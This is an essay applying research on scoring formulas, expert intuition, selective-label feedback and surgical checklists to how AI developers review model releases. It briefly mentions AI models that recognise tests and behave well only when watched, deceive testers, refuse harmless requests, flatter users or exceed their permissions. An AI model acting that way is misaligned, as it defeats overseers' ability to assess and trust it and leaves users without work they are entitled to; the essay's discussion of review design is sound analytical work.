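Even very crude formulas do well. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes 111 psychology students at the University of Oregon, whose performance staff rated on a scale from "dropped out in academic difficulty" to "outstanding". Dawes tried to predict those ratings from three facts in the students' original applications: a test score, undergraduate grades and how selective their previous college was.

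The admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the later ratings. Regression, which finds the weights that best fit past cases, reached 0.38 when Dawes tested its weights on students whose data had not been used to fit them. He then put the three facts on a common scale and weighted them equally, and the correlation was 0.48. The committee's figure is based on only 23 students, because its rating scale had changed from year to year, so the exact gap between the committee and the formulas is uncertain.

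Equal weights can predict better than weights fitted by regression, because regression also fits the quirks of a small sample. Dawes says fitted weights become the better choice only with 15 or 20 past cases for each fact in the formula. A release review with five ratings would therefore need 75 to 100 earlier releases with known outcomes. David Robinson's safety reports for OpenAI covered only 12 launches. A developer with so few launches can realistically use only equal weights or weights chosen by experts.

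The other reason is consistency. Researchers can work out the average weight an expert gives each fact by fitting a formula to the expert's past verdicts. When they apply those weights to every case, the formula usually predicts better than the expert. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg tested this with 29 clinical psychologists who used personality-test profiles to tell neurosis from psychosis. For 26 of them, the formula fitted to their verdicts was more accurate than they were. Their average weights were sound enough, but they did not apply them consistently.

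Dawes knew of one published exception. Bank loan officers looked at the finances of 60 firms and judged which 30 would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time on average, and formulas built from their judgements were right 72% of the time. Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling some skewed financial ratios and found that 72% of the formulas outperformed the officers they were modelled on. A formula's performance therefore depends on how people prepare its data.

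An expert who departs from their usual weights might be responding to something real about the case. If so, their verdicts should contain useful information that a formula lacks. Kuncel and colleagues report that researchers have looked for this information and typically found little or none.

Formulas still depend on experts to choose what to rate and then rate it. In a study that Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded particular features, and rated the overall severity. The overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients would live, but a formula combining the features that the same doctors had coded did. Dawes concludes that people are good at picking out the right information but bad at combining it.

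### An example with three ratings

In a hypothetical example, reviewers rate each model from 0 to 10 for dangerous capability, weakness of safeguards and gaps in testing, with higher numbers meaning more danger. A fixed rule weights the three ratings equally and holds back any model that averages 5 or above. A judge uses the same cut-off but gives 60% of the weight to whichever rating has caught their attention and 20% to each of the others.

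| Model | Capability | Safeguards | Testing | Fixed rule | Judge's main concern | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4.0, release | Capability | 5.6, hold |
| B | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4.0, release | Safeguards | 3.2, release |
| C | 8 | 8 | 2 | 6.0, hold | Testing | 4.4, release |

Models A and B have identical ratings, but the judge holds back one and releases the other. The judge also releases C, which is as capable as the others and much less well protected, because its thorough testing happened to stand out. The judge's average weight for each rating across the three cases is one-third, the same as the rule's, so the judge could honestly say that all three ratings matter equally.

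The arithmetic doesn't prove that the rule is right about C, because the judge may have had a good reason to give testing unusual weight there. But changing the weights from case to case helps only when the changes reflect real differences between the cases, and research on experts' unexplained departures from rules gives little reason to expect that they do.

Averaging ratings with equal weights works badly when one rating determines how far the others can be trusted, which is likely to be common in release reviews. For example, a model that scores 0 for capability, 0 for safeguards and 10 for gaps in testing averages 3.3 and passes easily, even though the reassuring zeros came from very little testing.

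### What happens when people can override the formula

Few organisations make decisions by formula alone. More often, a person can override the formula's recommendation, which should combine the strengths of formulas and human judgement if people override it in the right cases.

Hiring managers don't seem to make better choices when they overrule a job test. In *Discretion in Hiring*, the economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied companies that had introduced a test for applicants but let managers hire against its recommendation. Managers who overruled the test more often had hires who left sooner, which suggests they weren't spotting talent that the test had missed.

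In US bail decisions, a judge decides whether a defendant can go home before trial, often with an algorithm's estimate of the risk of misconduct. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them made overrides that were no better than random. The data come from one US city and begin in October 2016, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

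The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it, so some people evidently know something that the formula leaves out. A developer would want such people as reviewers, but the researchers could identify them only by analysing outcomes. A release reviewer who makes only a few overrides a year, most with no clear result, might never produce enough evidence to show which group they belong to.

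When a judge detains someone, nobody finds out whether that person would have behaved well if freed, so Angelova and colleagues had to develop new statistical methods to judge the accuracy of bail decisions from an incomplete record of outcomes. A developer that holds a model back likewise never learns what would have happened after a public release, so its records can show when a review missed a danger, but almost never when it held back a model unnecessarily.

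Public attention doesn't necessarily improve overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing competitive elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed. Release reviewers might react similarly in the months after a widely reported incident, holding back more models without getting better at choosing which ones. This is a guess from a rather different setting, but a developer could check it against its own decisions.

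### A final impression after separate ratings

The classic case for structured judgement comes from an interview that Daniel Kahneman designed for the Israeli army as a young officer in the 1950s and described in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Before then, interviewers chatted with each recruit, formed a general impression and predicted how good a soldier the recruit would be, but their predictions were nearly worthless.

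Kahneman had army interviewers ask recruits factual questions about one trait at a time, such as punctuality or sociability, and score each trait before moving to the next. The interviewers complained that he was turning them into robots. In response, he told them to finish by closing their eyes, imagining the recruit as a soldier and giving an overall score. The total of the separate ratings predicted performance much better than the impressions interviewers had relied on before. To his surprise, the closed-eyes score did about as well as the total and added information that the separate ratings lacked.

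Kahneman changed the questions, the scoring and the order together, so the study can't quite establish that intuition works if it comes last. The interviewers may simply have had better facts on which to base their intuition. Either explanation would favour rating the parts first, but if the better facts explain the result, a reviewer who already has good facts might not gain much from it.

Violence assessment offers a bigger sample of studies. Some tools add up the items by formula, while others have the assessor rate set items and then choose an overall level of risk. Palo Alto University cites a 2008 survey of 113 studies in which tools of the second kind predicted about as well as formulas, particularly when researchers used the assessor's final rating rather than the sum of the items. A 2011 analysis of 68 studies also found the two kinds comparable. Letting the assessor choose the final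 rating therefore did not obviously make predictions less accurate, in contrast to the unaided judgements that Viljoen and Goossens examined.

Both kinds of tool tend to perform better in studies by their own designers. In a further analysis that Palo Alto University describes, designers' studies reported predictive validity about twice as high as independent studies did. None of the 25 studies involving a designer disclosed the conflict of interest. An AI developer that wrote a scoring rule, applied it to its own models and reported how well it worked would have much the same conflict, so independent checks matter here even if everyone is honest.

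### Decisions with no past outcomes

Dawes partly answers the common objection that a formula needs a record of past outcomes, which a review of an unprecedented system lacks. With equal weights, reviewers need only choose the ratings and judge whether a higher score on each predicts a better or worse outcome. In his example, an admissions committee wants to predict lifelong professional fulfilment, which nobody can define well or measure for decades. The committee can still add up ratings of intelligence, past achievement and letters of recommendation. Kuncel and colleagues would let several experts agree on unequal weights in advance, and then apply those weights identically to every case.

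This answers only the part of the objection about building the rule. Without data on outcomes, the developer still can't find out whether the rule works, whether any of its ratings are useless, or where the cut-off should be. A reviewer who relies on unaided judgement has the same problem, so the lack of data is a reason to trust both less and doesn't favour intuition over a rule.

A related worry is that a formula may go out of date as circumstances change. Kuncel and colleagues reply that the main dimensions of job performance have been stable for decades, and that formulas remain useful even when the correct weights change considerably. A formula would become seriously misleading only if a rating that used to predict good performance began to predict poor performance, which they say nobody has observed in the literature.

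AI testing could plausibly produce that reversal. A clean record in safety tests is mildly reassuring when the model is weak, but if the model can recognise a test, the record might mean only that it behaves well when watched. If the new models that did better on the tests were also better at deceiving testers, a rule that rewarded clean records would favour the more deceptive models. Human reviewers could make the same mistake, but they can at least ask why a result looks too good.

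### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known argument against following a formula blindly. In his example, a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but you know that he broke his leg this morning. In that case you would be right to ignore the prediction. The formula has no term for broken legs, and could hardly have one, because they are too rare to show up in the data.

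Release reviews will also have broken-leg cases, in which a rare fact that the formula leaves out should override its result. For example, a model's risk ratings might all be low when, the day before launch, a tester shows that a flaw in the login system lets anyone reach a version without filters. A sensible reviewer would not release the model, even though its total was still under the limit.

People too often think a case is an exception that justifies overriding the formula. The hiring managers and most of the bail judges presumably thought they had good reasons for their overrides. Larrick and Feiler (2015) note in *Expertise in Decision Making* that people who feel 90% sure of a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time, so a strong feeling that a case is special is weak evidence that it is.

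Meehl's example is persuasive because anyone can verify the cast, and everyone knows that a person wearing one is unlikely to go out for the evening. The login flaw is similar. A reviewer's vague unease about some test logs can't be verified in this way, and a strict rule would disallow it. But the same rule would have disallowed the fire officer's decision to pull his crew out of the burning house, which was correct even though he had only vague unease to go on.

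Comparing the harm from each kind of error helps with this conflict. If releasing an unsafe model does 99 times the harm of holding a safe one, a reviewer's unease can justify a hold even if it implies only a 2% chance that the model is unsafe. Releasing a model that the rule would hold requires more than 99% confidence that it is safe, and people who feel 99% confident are probably right less often than that. The evidence against overrides therefore applies most strongly to those that favour release. Overrides that favour holding are easier to defend, although a reviewer who is uneasy about every model doesn't help decide which ones to hold.

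### Which parts of a release decision have outcomes

None of these comparisons involved AI release reviewers. Whether anyone could run one depends on the part of the decision.

Routine safeguards offer the best prospects for comparing expert judgement with formulas. A filter either blocks a harmful request or lets it through, and staff can check a sample of logged requests to see which happened. Alerts during training and internal use can also be checked, because a later investigation can usually establish whether staff were right to dismiss one as a false positive. A developer with a few hundred such alerts could run Meehl's comparison directly by giving its staff and a simple formula the same information and scoring their judgements against what the investigations found.

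Developers can also check whether test results before release predict ordinary behaviour afterwards, such as how often a model exceeds its permissions. This would show which ratings to include in a scoring rule. There are few releases, but each produces many interactions, so the comparison could be quite precise for common faults. It would be less informative about a new kind of model.

Records of misuse are less complete because a developer sees only the abusive accounts it catches. A month with few recorded cases could mean good safeguards or poor detection. Once the public has downloaded a model's weights, the developer sees very little of how people use it.

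There is no usable set of outcomes for the harms that the highest thresholds exist to prevent, such as a model helping someone to build a biological weapon. If one release in 100 led to a disaster, a developer with 20 releases a year would see one case every five years on average, and its models would have changed greatly by then. Outcomes also cannot determine how much worse a miss is than a false hold. People must make that value judgement before a formula can apply it consistently.

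Some questions about dangerous capability fall in between. A developer could test whether cheap automated evaluations predict what expert red-teamers later conclude about the same model. The experts' conclusion is an opinion and might be wrong, but the staff ratings that Dawes predicted in Oregon were also fallible opinions. A rule that predicted the experts' conclusions well would at least help reviewers predict when expensive red-teaming was likely to change their minds.

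## When a release reviewer's intuition deserves trust

Formulas usually combine known facts better than experts do, yet the fire officer who pulled his crew out of the burning house was right to act on unease he couldn't explain. Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career demonstrating faulty intuitions, and Gary Klein, whose team interviewed that officer, worked together for several years to reconcile such findings. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they conclude that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is right. The environment they work in and the chances they have had to learn from it are a better guide.

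### The two conditions

Kahneman and Klein adopt Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as simply the recognition of patterns stored in memory. Intuition can be skilled only under two conditions.

The first condition is that the environment has regular cues, meaning things a person can observe that have a stable relationship to what happens next. A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses, even if firefighters can't say what the sign is. Public information about a single stock gives almost no sign of its future price, because traders would already have acted on it. An environment can have regular cues and still be uncertain. Good poker players, for example, lose many hands but win over time because they make better bets.

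The second condition is enough practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighters who enter a skyscraper with hidden damage to its heat shielding don't meet it, because they have had no chance to learn whatever cues to the danger may exist.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments where this happens "wicked". He gives the example of an early 20th-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands, so he infected the people he had picked out and his hunches kept coming true. Brooker (2019), in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, applies Hogarth's idea to computer systems and argues that engineers should build "kind" ones, in which people learn the right lesson from experience.

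A person can meet both conditions in one part of a job and fail them in another. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is normal in a profession. Professionals often can't tell which tasks fall outside their skill.

### Confidence is a poor guide

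People feel confident when their information forms a coherent story, even if the information is poor. Flimsy evidence can therefore produce a lot of confidence when it is repeated. A release reviewer who reads five favourable summaries of the same test run might feel much surer than after reading one, despite having learned nothing more.

Neither experience nor high stakes reliably reduces overconfidence. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), lawyers predicted whether they would reach their goals in their own cases. They were overconfident on the whole, and those with more years in practice were no better calibrated. Asking some of them to list reasons why they might fail did not improve their calibration. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, cite evidence that larger payoffs do not necessarily reduce extreme overconfidence. They also note that people will seek expert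 help with an important decision only if they know they need it.

Experts are better at noticing when something breaks the usual pattern than at telling which of their own intuitions are good. Kahneman and Klein treat the first ability as a mark of real expertise and say that people mostly lack the second. A tester who reports that a log looks unlike any they have read is probably using a more reliable ability than a manager who feels sure that the model is fine.

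### Where Kahneman and Klein still differed

In a joint interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein said people should never simply act on a gut feeling. He would treat it as "an important data point" and then deliberately test whether it makes sense. Kahneman, usually the more sceptical of the two, said people who are short of time have to follow their intuition.

Kahneman and Klein disagreed about checklists. Klein wants pilots to use them but thinks they are less useful in ambiguous situations. He and Woods also argued that the hard part in such situations is knowing when a rule applies. Kahneman thinks people need checklists most in those situations, because a list can curb overconfidence even when it can't prevent errors. To some extent they had different lists in mind. Kahneman's would include questions about where each number came from, whether the sources are independent, and whether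 the leader's opinion has influenced everyone else. Reviewers can answer those questions even about a model unlike any they have seen, so Klein's objection seems weaker against this kind of list.

Kahneman and Klein also disagreed about when to use intuition. Kahneman would postpone it as long as possible, because an early estimate anchors everything that follows. Klein worries that techniques for avoiding errors can hinder insights, and he thinks people need a quick first impression to decide which information is relevant. A release review can partly address both concerns if testers write down any unease when it arises and nobody proposes a verdict until the separate ratings are finished.

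Kahneman trusts intuition about unique problems less than Klein does. The two conditions they agreed on seem to support Kahneman's view, at least for release reviews, because nobody can have had feedback on a problem that is new to everyone.

### Familiar faults and new ones

Many faults recur from one version of a model to the next. A new model may refuse harmless requests, agree too readily with users or take actions beyond its permissions, much as its predecessor did. Testers who read thousands of transcripts often see the early signs of these faults, and within days of a release users start to complain about the ones that got through. Testers can therefore learn to recognise familiar faults reasonably well, so an experienced tester's hunch about one deserves a good deal of weight, and more than the hunch of a senior manager who has read only summaries.

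Rare or new harms meet neither condition. Reviewers have no usable record of outcomes for them, so they can't have learned which test results tend to precede these harms. The cues may also change between model versions, for instance when a new version can recognise tests.

Past launches can mislead reviewers about these harms, just as the typhoid patients misled the physician. A reviewer who has approved twenty models, none of which caused a disaster, may conclude that they can tell which models are safe, when the models were too weak to do serious damage. That experience may not apply to a model with a new capability. The National Academies' *Helpful Shortcut or Harmful Bias?* (2026), a guide to decision-making, suggests checking for this problem by asking whether something about the situation is new.

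A tester's unease is also harder to interpret when the model is unfamiliar. Like the fire officer, a tester notices that something is odd by knowing what is normal. If a new model differs from its predecessors in almost every way, almost everything about it will seem odd, including the parts that are safe.

### Held releases give one-sided feedback

When a developer holds back a model, nobody finds out whether it would have caused harm. The same is true of defendants whom judges detain. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, which *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) defines as a lack of observed outcomes under one of the possible decisions. Banks have it too, because they can't see whether an applicant they refused a loan would have defaulted.

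Using only the approved cases doesn't solve the problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which the decision-maker accepts only one type of case, and every accepted case turns out the same way. Collecting more of these cases teaches the decision-maker nothing about the other type. Similarly, if a release reviewer held back ten models, the record would be consistent with their having prevented ten disasters or none.

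Investigating a model held back from release gives the reviewer only partial feedback. If engineers find a serious fault, the reviewer learns that the fault was real, but not how much harm it would have done. If they find nothing, the model may have been sound or the search may have missed a fault.

Lenders can partly solve this problem because different loan officers follow different rules. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that an applicant whom one officer would refuse may get a loan from another. The repayment record then gives some evidence about the applicants the stricter officer would have refused. A release review normally produces one verdict per model, so the closest equivalent is a case in which colleagues overrule a reviewer. If reviewers record their views before the discussion and the developer releases the model despite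 an objection, the outcome tests that objection. This happened in 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had seemed slightly off to some testers, then withdrew it.

### How well doctors' hunches predict illness

Nobody seems to have measured how well release reviewers' unease predicts faults, but several studies have measured doctors'. Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012), in *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children*, asked Belgian doctors to record both their clinical assessment of each child and any feeling that something was wrong, even if they couldn't explain it. Of the 3,369 children the doctors assessed as not seriously ill, six later went to hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had felt uneasy about two of those six and 44 of the others.

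A likelihood ratio expresses this by comparing how often the feeling occurs in sick children with how often it occurs in healthy ones. Here the ratio was 25.5, which is very high, but with only six sick children the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 82. Even a strong signal produces mostly false alarms when the problem is rare. Only 2 of the 46 children who prompted unease, or about 4%, had a serious infection.

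Other studies found weaker signals. Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues (2019), in *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, studied 162 children with fever at a children's emergency department in Riga and found that doctors' unease had a likelihood ratio of 3.1. The ratio was 4.9 for qualified paediatricians and 2.4 for trainees. In 21 of the 23 cases where unease was correct, the doctor had also noted at least one recognised warning sign, so unease may have added little to a checklist of those signs. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, a study of 8,394 children with coughs in England, found that after adjusting for other factors, unease did not predict which children would come back sicker.

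Experience helped in some studies and not in others. Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the role of GPs’ gut feelings in diagnosing cancer*, describe a Dutch study of patients whom family doctors referred on a gut feeling. Cancer was found in 43% of those referred by the more experienced doctors, compared with 26% of those referred by doctors with under 15 years' experience. In the Belgian study, junior doctors felt uneasy more often than senior ones, but their unease was about as informative.

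Doctors are also more likely to investigate patients who make them uneasy, which could inflate these figures. In a Norwegian study that Friedemann Smith and colleagues reviewed, doctors investigated about 90% of patients when they had a gut feeling about cancer and 31% when they didn't. Some cancers in the second group may have gone undiagnosed during the study.

### What one uneasy reviewer adds

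As an invented example, suppose 5% of a developer's planned releases have a serious hidden fault. A reviewer feels uneasy about 60% of the faulty models and 20% of the sound ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3, close to the figure from Riga. Out of 1,000 planned releases, 50 would be faulty and 950 sound.

| Reaction | Faulty models | Sound models | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer: uneasy | 30 | 190 | 13.6% |
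| One reviewer: not uneasy | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |
| Two reviewers: both uneasy | 18 | 38 | 32.1% |
| Two reviewers: one uneasy | 24 | 304 | 7.3% |
| Two reviewers: neither uneasy | 8 | 608 | 1.3% |

One reviewer's unease raises the chance of a fault from 5% to about 14%, but the model is still probably sound. A second uneasy reviewer raises the chance to about 32%.

The figures for two reviewers assume that their errors are independent, so one reviewer's false alarm doesn't make the other's more likely. If the second reviewer became uneasy only after hearing the first one's concerns, the chance of a fault stays at about 14%. If both reviewers read the same misleading log, the chance would be somewhere between 14% and the figure for independent reviewers. Kahneman suggests having people write down their conclusions before a meeting, which would prevent reviewers from influencing each other but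 wouldn't help if they had both read the same misleading log.

A developer couldn't easily check whether a reviewer's unease had a likelihood ratio of 3. With twelve planned releases a year, 5% of them faulty, it would get a faulty model about once every 20 months and need nearly 17 years to collect ten. Even ten might not be enough to tell a skilled reviewer from an unskilled one. An unskilled reviewer who was uneasy about a random 20% of models would have a 12% chance of being uneasy about at least four of the ten faulty ones. The skilled reviewer would have a 17% chance of being uneasy about four or fewer.

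These figures are also optimistic because they assume that every fault is eventually discovered. If the developer held back every model that made the reviewer uneasy and released the rest, its record of harmful releases would contain only faults the reviewer had missed. Planting known faults in test models would give reviewers faster feedback, but only on the kinds of fault that somebody had thought to plant.

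### When a hold pays

Whether a 14% chance of a fault justifies a hold depends on the costs. Let C be the cost of a delay, L the harm from releasing a faulty model, and p the probability that the model is faulty. A hold costs C whether or not the model is faulty, since the launch slips either way. A release has an expected cost of p × L. The hold is therefore cheaper when p × L > C, or equivalently:

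p > C / L

If a serious fault would do ten times as much harm as the delay, the developer should hold the release whenever the chance of such a fault is above 10%.

This is the earlier rule, p > H / (H + M), with the harm from delay, C, written separately. H, the harm from a false hold, equals C. M, the extra harm from releasing a faulty model instead of holding it, equals L − C because a correct hold also causes delay. H / (H + M) therefore simplifies to C / L.

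Doctors use the same reasoning to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's model, in which the treatment threshold is the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have equal expected value. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when it is fairly unlikely, because untreated malaria can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

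The rule of holding a release when p > C / L assumes that the hold will prevent the harm, and this is its most doubtful assumption when the reason for the hold is a vague feeling. If the engineers don't know what to look for, they may release the same fault a month later. When a hold has only an even chance of removing the fault, the threshold doubles to 2C / L. The rule also needs a sound estimate of p, so if the estimate combines several reviewers' reactions, their errors must be independent. Someone must also decide whose losses to count, because the developer bears most of the cost of a delay, while the public may bear most of the harm from a bad release. A developer that counts only its own losses will set the threshold too high.

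*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that a medical test is useful only if its result could change what people do. The same is true of a reviewer's unease. In the invented example, the chance of a fault is 13.6% if a single reviewer is uneasy and 2.6% if they aren't. The reaction therefore affects whether to release only when the threshold for holding lies between those figures, which happens when a fault would do roughly 7 to 39 times as much harm as the delay. If a fault would do 100 times as much harm, the threshold is 1%, and the developer should hold even when two independent reviewers both feel fine about the model. For harms that large, the developer needs much stronger evidence of safety than the absence of unease.

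### Investigating before the verdict

Reviewers can also investigate further before they decide. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes how doctors do this, using two thresholds for how likely the disease is. Doctors do nothing below the lower threshold, treat without further tests above the upper one, and investigate in between.

To extend the invented example to this choice, suppose a hold causes a loss of 10 units and always removes the fault, while releasing a faulty model causes a loss of 50 units. A short investigation causes a loss of 1.5 units, finds half of all serious faults and raises no false alarms. The developer holds the model if the investigation finds a fault and releases it otherwise. The table gives the expected loss from each choice.

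| Evidence | Chance of a fault | Release now | Investigate first | Hold now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer has reported yet | 5% | 2.5 | 3.0 | 10 |
| One reviewer is uneasy | 13.6% | 6.8 | 5.6 | 10 |
| Two independent reviewers are uneasy | 32.1% | 16.1 | 11.1 | 10 |

If one reviewer is uneasy, investigating is the best choice, even though the chance of a fault is well below the 20% that would justify an immediate hold. If two are uneasy, the developer should hold the release immediately. The case for investigating would be even stronger if holds without a specific lead often failed to remove the fault.

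An investigation that finds nothing doesn't prove that the reviewer was wrong. In this example it lowers the chance of a fault from 13.6% to 7.3%. That is still higher than before the reviewer spoke up, but low enough to make release the option with the lowest expected loss. If the potential harm were greater, a 7.3% chance would justify a hold.

Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend that a doctor who feels uneasy about a child be required to examine the child fully, seek advice from someone more experienced, and tell the parents what to watch for. When a release reviewer feels uneasy about a model, a colleague who hasn't heard the concern could read the same logs, testers could probe whatever prompted it, and the developer could decide before release which signs would make it withdraw the model.

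Intuition can't help a review if reviewers keep their unease to themselves. Some of the family doctors in the studies that Friedemann Smith and colleagues reviewed left gut feelings out of referral letters. Others reported that specialists had rejected referrals based on gut feelings for lack of evidence, in some cases for patients who later turned out to have cancer. Reviewers may also withhold concerns if they have to justify each one before anyone will look into it. A review form could let them request an investigation without giving a reason, but require evidence for the final verdict.

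## Trials of checklists in hospitals and cockpits

Even a reviewer with excellent judgement can forget a familiar step. Checklists exist to prevent this, and most of the evidence on how well they work comes from hospitals, with a little from aviation.

### How a checklist works

The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items are facts that someone in the room can verify, such as whether the count of needles and sponges is complete. Others call for a short conversation. Just before the incision, team members introduce themselves by name and role, and the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each go over their concerns about the operation.

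The most obvious benefit of checklists is that they aid memory. *Checking all the boxes* (Alfred, Barg-Walkow and colleagues, 2024) explains that people who know a task well perform it with little conscious thought, so their typical errors are slips and lapses. People facing an unfamiliar task are more likely to misread the situation or reason badly about it. A memory aid can therefore help even the best surgeon, but it does little to correct bad reasoning.

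The checklist also makes the team pause before an irreversible step and gives everyone a set time to speak up. Introductions and a round of concerns might have helped the fire commander who gave too little weight to an unfamiliar captain's warning.

A short meeting could give hospital staff the same pause and conversation as a checklist, without any written items, so when a checklist trial succeeds, it is hard to tell how much the list itself contributed.

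People use lists in two main ways. With a read–do list, they read each item and carry it out before moving to the next. With a do–confirm list, they work from memory and then check the list for anything they have missed. The surgical checklist is do–confirm. Alfred and colleagues suggest read–do for people who are only fairly familiar with a procedure, and do–confirm for tasks that people have learnt thoroughly. A do–confirm list lets experts work in their own way, but it protects them only if they look again before answering instead of answering from memory, which is quicker.

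### Three studies of the surgical checklist

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals around the world adopted a surgical checklist. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reported a randomised trial in Norway, which is a stronger design. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) also compared patients before and after adoption, but in nearly every hospital that performs surgery in a province of 13 million people.

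| | Haynes and colleagues | Haugen and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | 8 hospitals in 8 countries | 5 specialties in 2 hospitals | 101 hospitals |
| Cases before | 3,733 | 2,212 | 109,341 |
| Cases after | 3,955 | 3,083 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 1.6% to 1.0% (not significant) | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 19.9% to 12.4% | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) |

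The complication rates aren't comparable between studies, because each team defined and recorded complications differently.

### Eight hospitals, before and after

Besides deaths and complications, Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics in the hour before the incision. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%, but teams still omitted at least one step for more than four patients in ten.

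Complications did not consistently fall most in the hospitals that improved most on the six steps. They should have if the list helped by preventing omissions.

| Hospital | All six steps, before | All six steps, after | Complications, before | Complications, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1% | 94.2% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 55.3% | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 30.8% | 51.0% | 13.5% | 9.7% |
| 4 | 67.1% | 63.7% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
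| 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 5.5% |
| 6 | 1.4% | 18.1% | 10.1% | 9.7% |
| 7 | 46.7% | 92.1% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 51.7% | 6.1% | 3.6% |

Hospital 5 is probably the study's best example of a checklist preventing a harmful omission. The share of patients who got antibiotics on time rose from 30% to 96%, and infections at the surgical site fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The hospital's score for completing all six steps stayed at zero because staff hardly ever carried out one of them, a formal assessment of the patient's airway.

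The result at Hospital 1 is harder to explain. Its teams already carried out nearly all of the six steps, yet complications fell by about 40%. The hospital had held no formal team briefings before the study, so the new conversations may have helped, as may checklist items that the researchers didn't track. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew they were being studied (the Hawthorne effect). The overall results held whether or not a data collector was in the operating room, but the teams knew about the study either way. The researchers had also told each hospital's project leader about weak points in its care before the checklist was introduced, which alone could have improved care.

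The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate these explanations. Haynes and colleagues kept it under a year to limit the effect of any general improvement in surgery, and the overall result held when they removed any one hospital from the analysis.

### A randomised trial in Norway

Haugen and colleagues used a stepped-wedge design, in which every group eventually gets the intervention but the groups start in a random order. The groups were five surgical specialties, and a new one adopted the checklist every three to four weeks. If surgery had been getting safer for some unrelated reason, complications should also have fallen in the specialties still waiting to adopt it.

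Complications fell to 11.5% in operations where staff used all three parts of the list. The table gives 12.4% because it covers every operation after the hospitals introduced the list. That figure is fairer because staff may skip the list in operations that are already going badly. The death figures cover only patients whose teams used the whole list. Nearly all of the fall in deaths came from the smaller hospital, where the rate fell from 1.9% to 0.2%.

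The two complication figures together imply a rate of about 15% in the 820 operations where staff skipped some or all of the list, well below the 19.9% before the list was introduced. Staff completed part of it in 613 of those operations, which might account for the difference. Something other than the list could also have been reducing complications.

The mix of patients also changed, with orthopaedic operations making up 33% of the comparison group and 55% of the group with full checklist use. After the researchers adjusted for specialty, urgency, patients' health and the date, the odds of a complication were still about twice as high without the checklist. But the trial had only five specialties to put in random order, so the conclusion relies heavily on these adjustments, and the thousands of operations make the trial look more precise than it is.

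*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, makes similar criticisms of the Norwegian trial. It found one other randomised trial, which assigned 700 patients at a hospital in India to surgery with or without the checklist. Deaths and bleeding fell, but the overall rate of complications did not. The surgical teams knew which group each patient was in and could easily have carried habits from one group to the other.

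### Why Ontario found so little

Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist, starting in July 2010. Urbach and colleagues compared operations in the three months before each hospital adopted its checklist with those in the three months afterwards. Their results were consistent with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. That range includes a useful benefit but excludes the near-halving of the death rate that Haynes and colleagues reported.

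Differences between the patients can't be the main reason Ontario's results differed from those of the eight-hospital study. Ontario's surgical patients were healthier on average, and 61% of them went home the same day, compared with about 10% in the eight-hospital study. A checklist can improve little in routine operations such as eye surgery. But even among Ontario's inpatients, the death rate fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, and that change could also have been due to chance.

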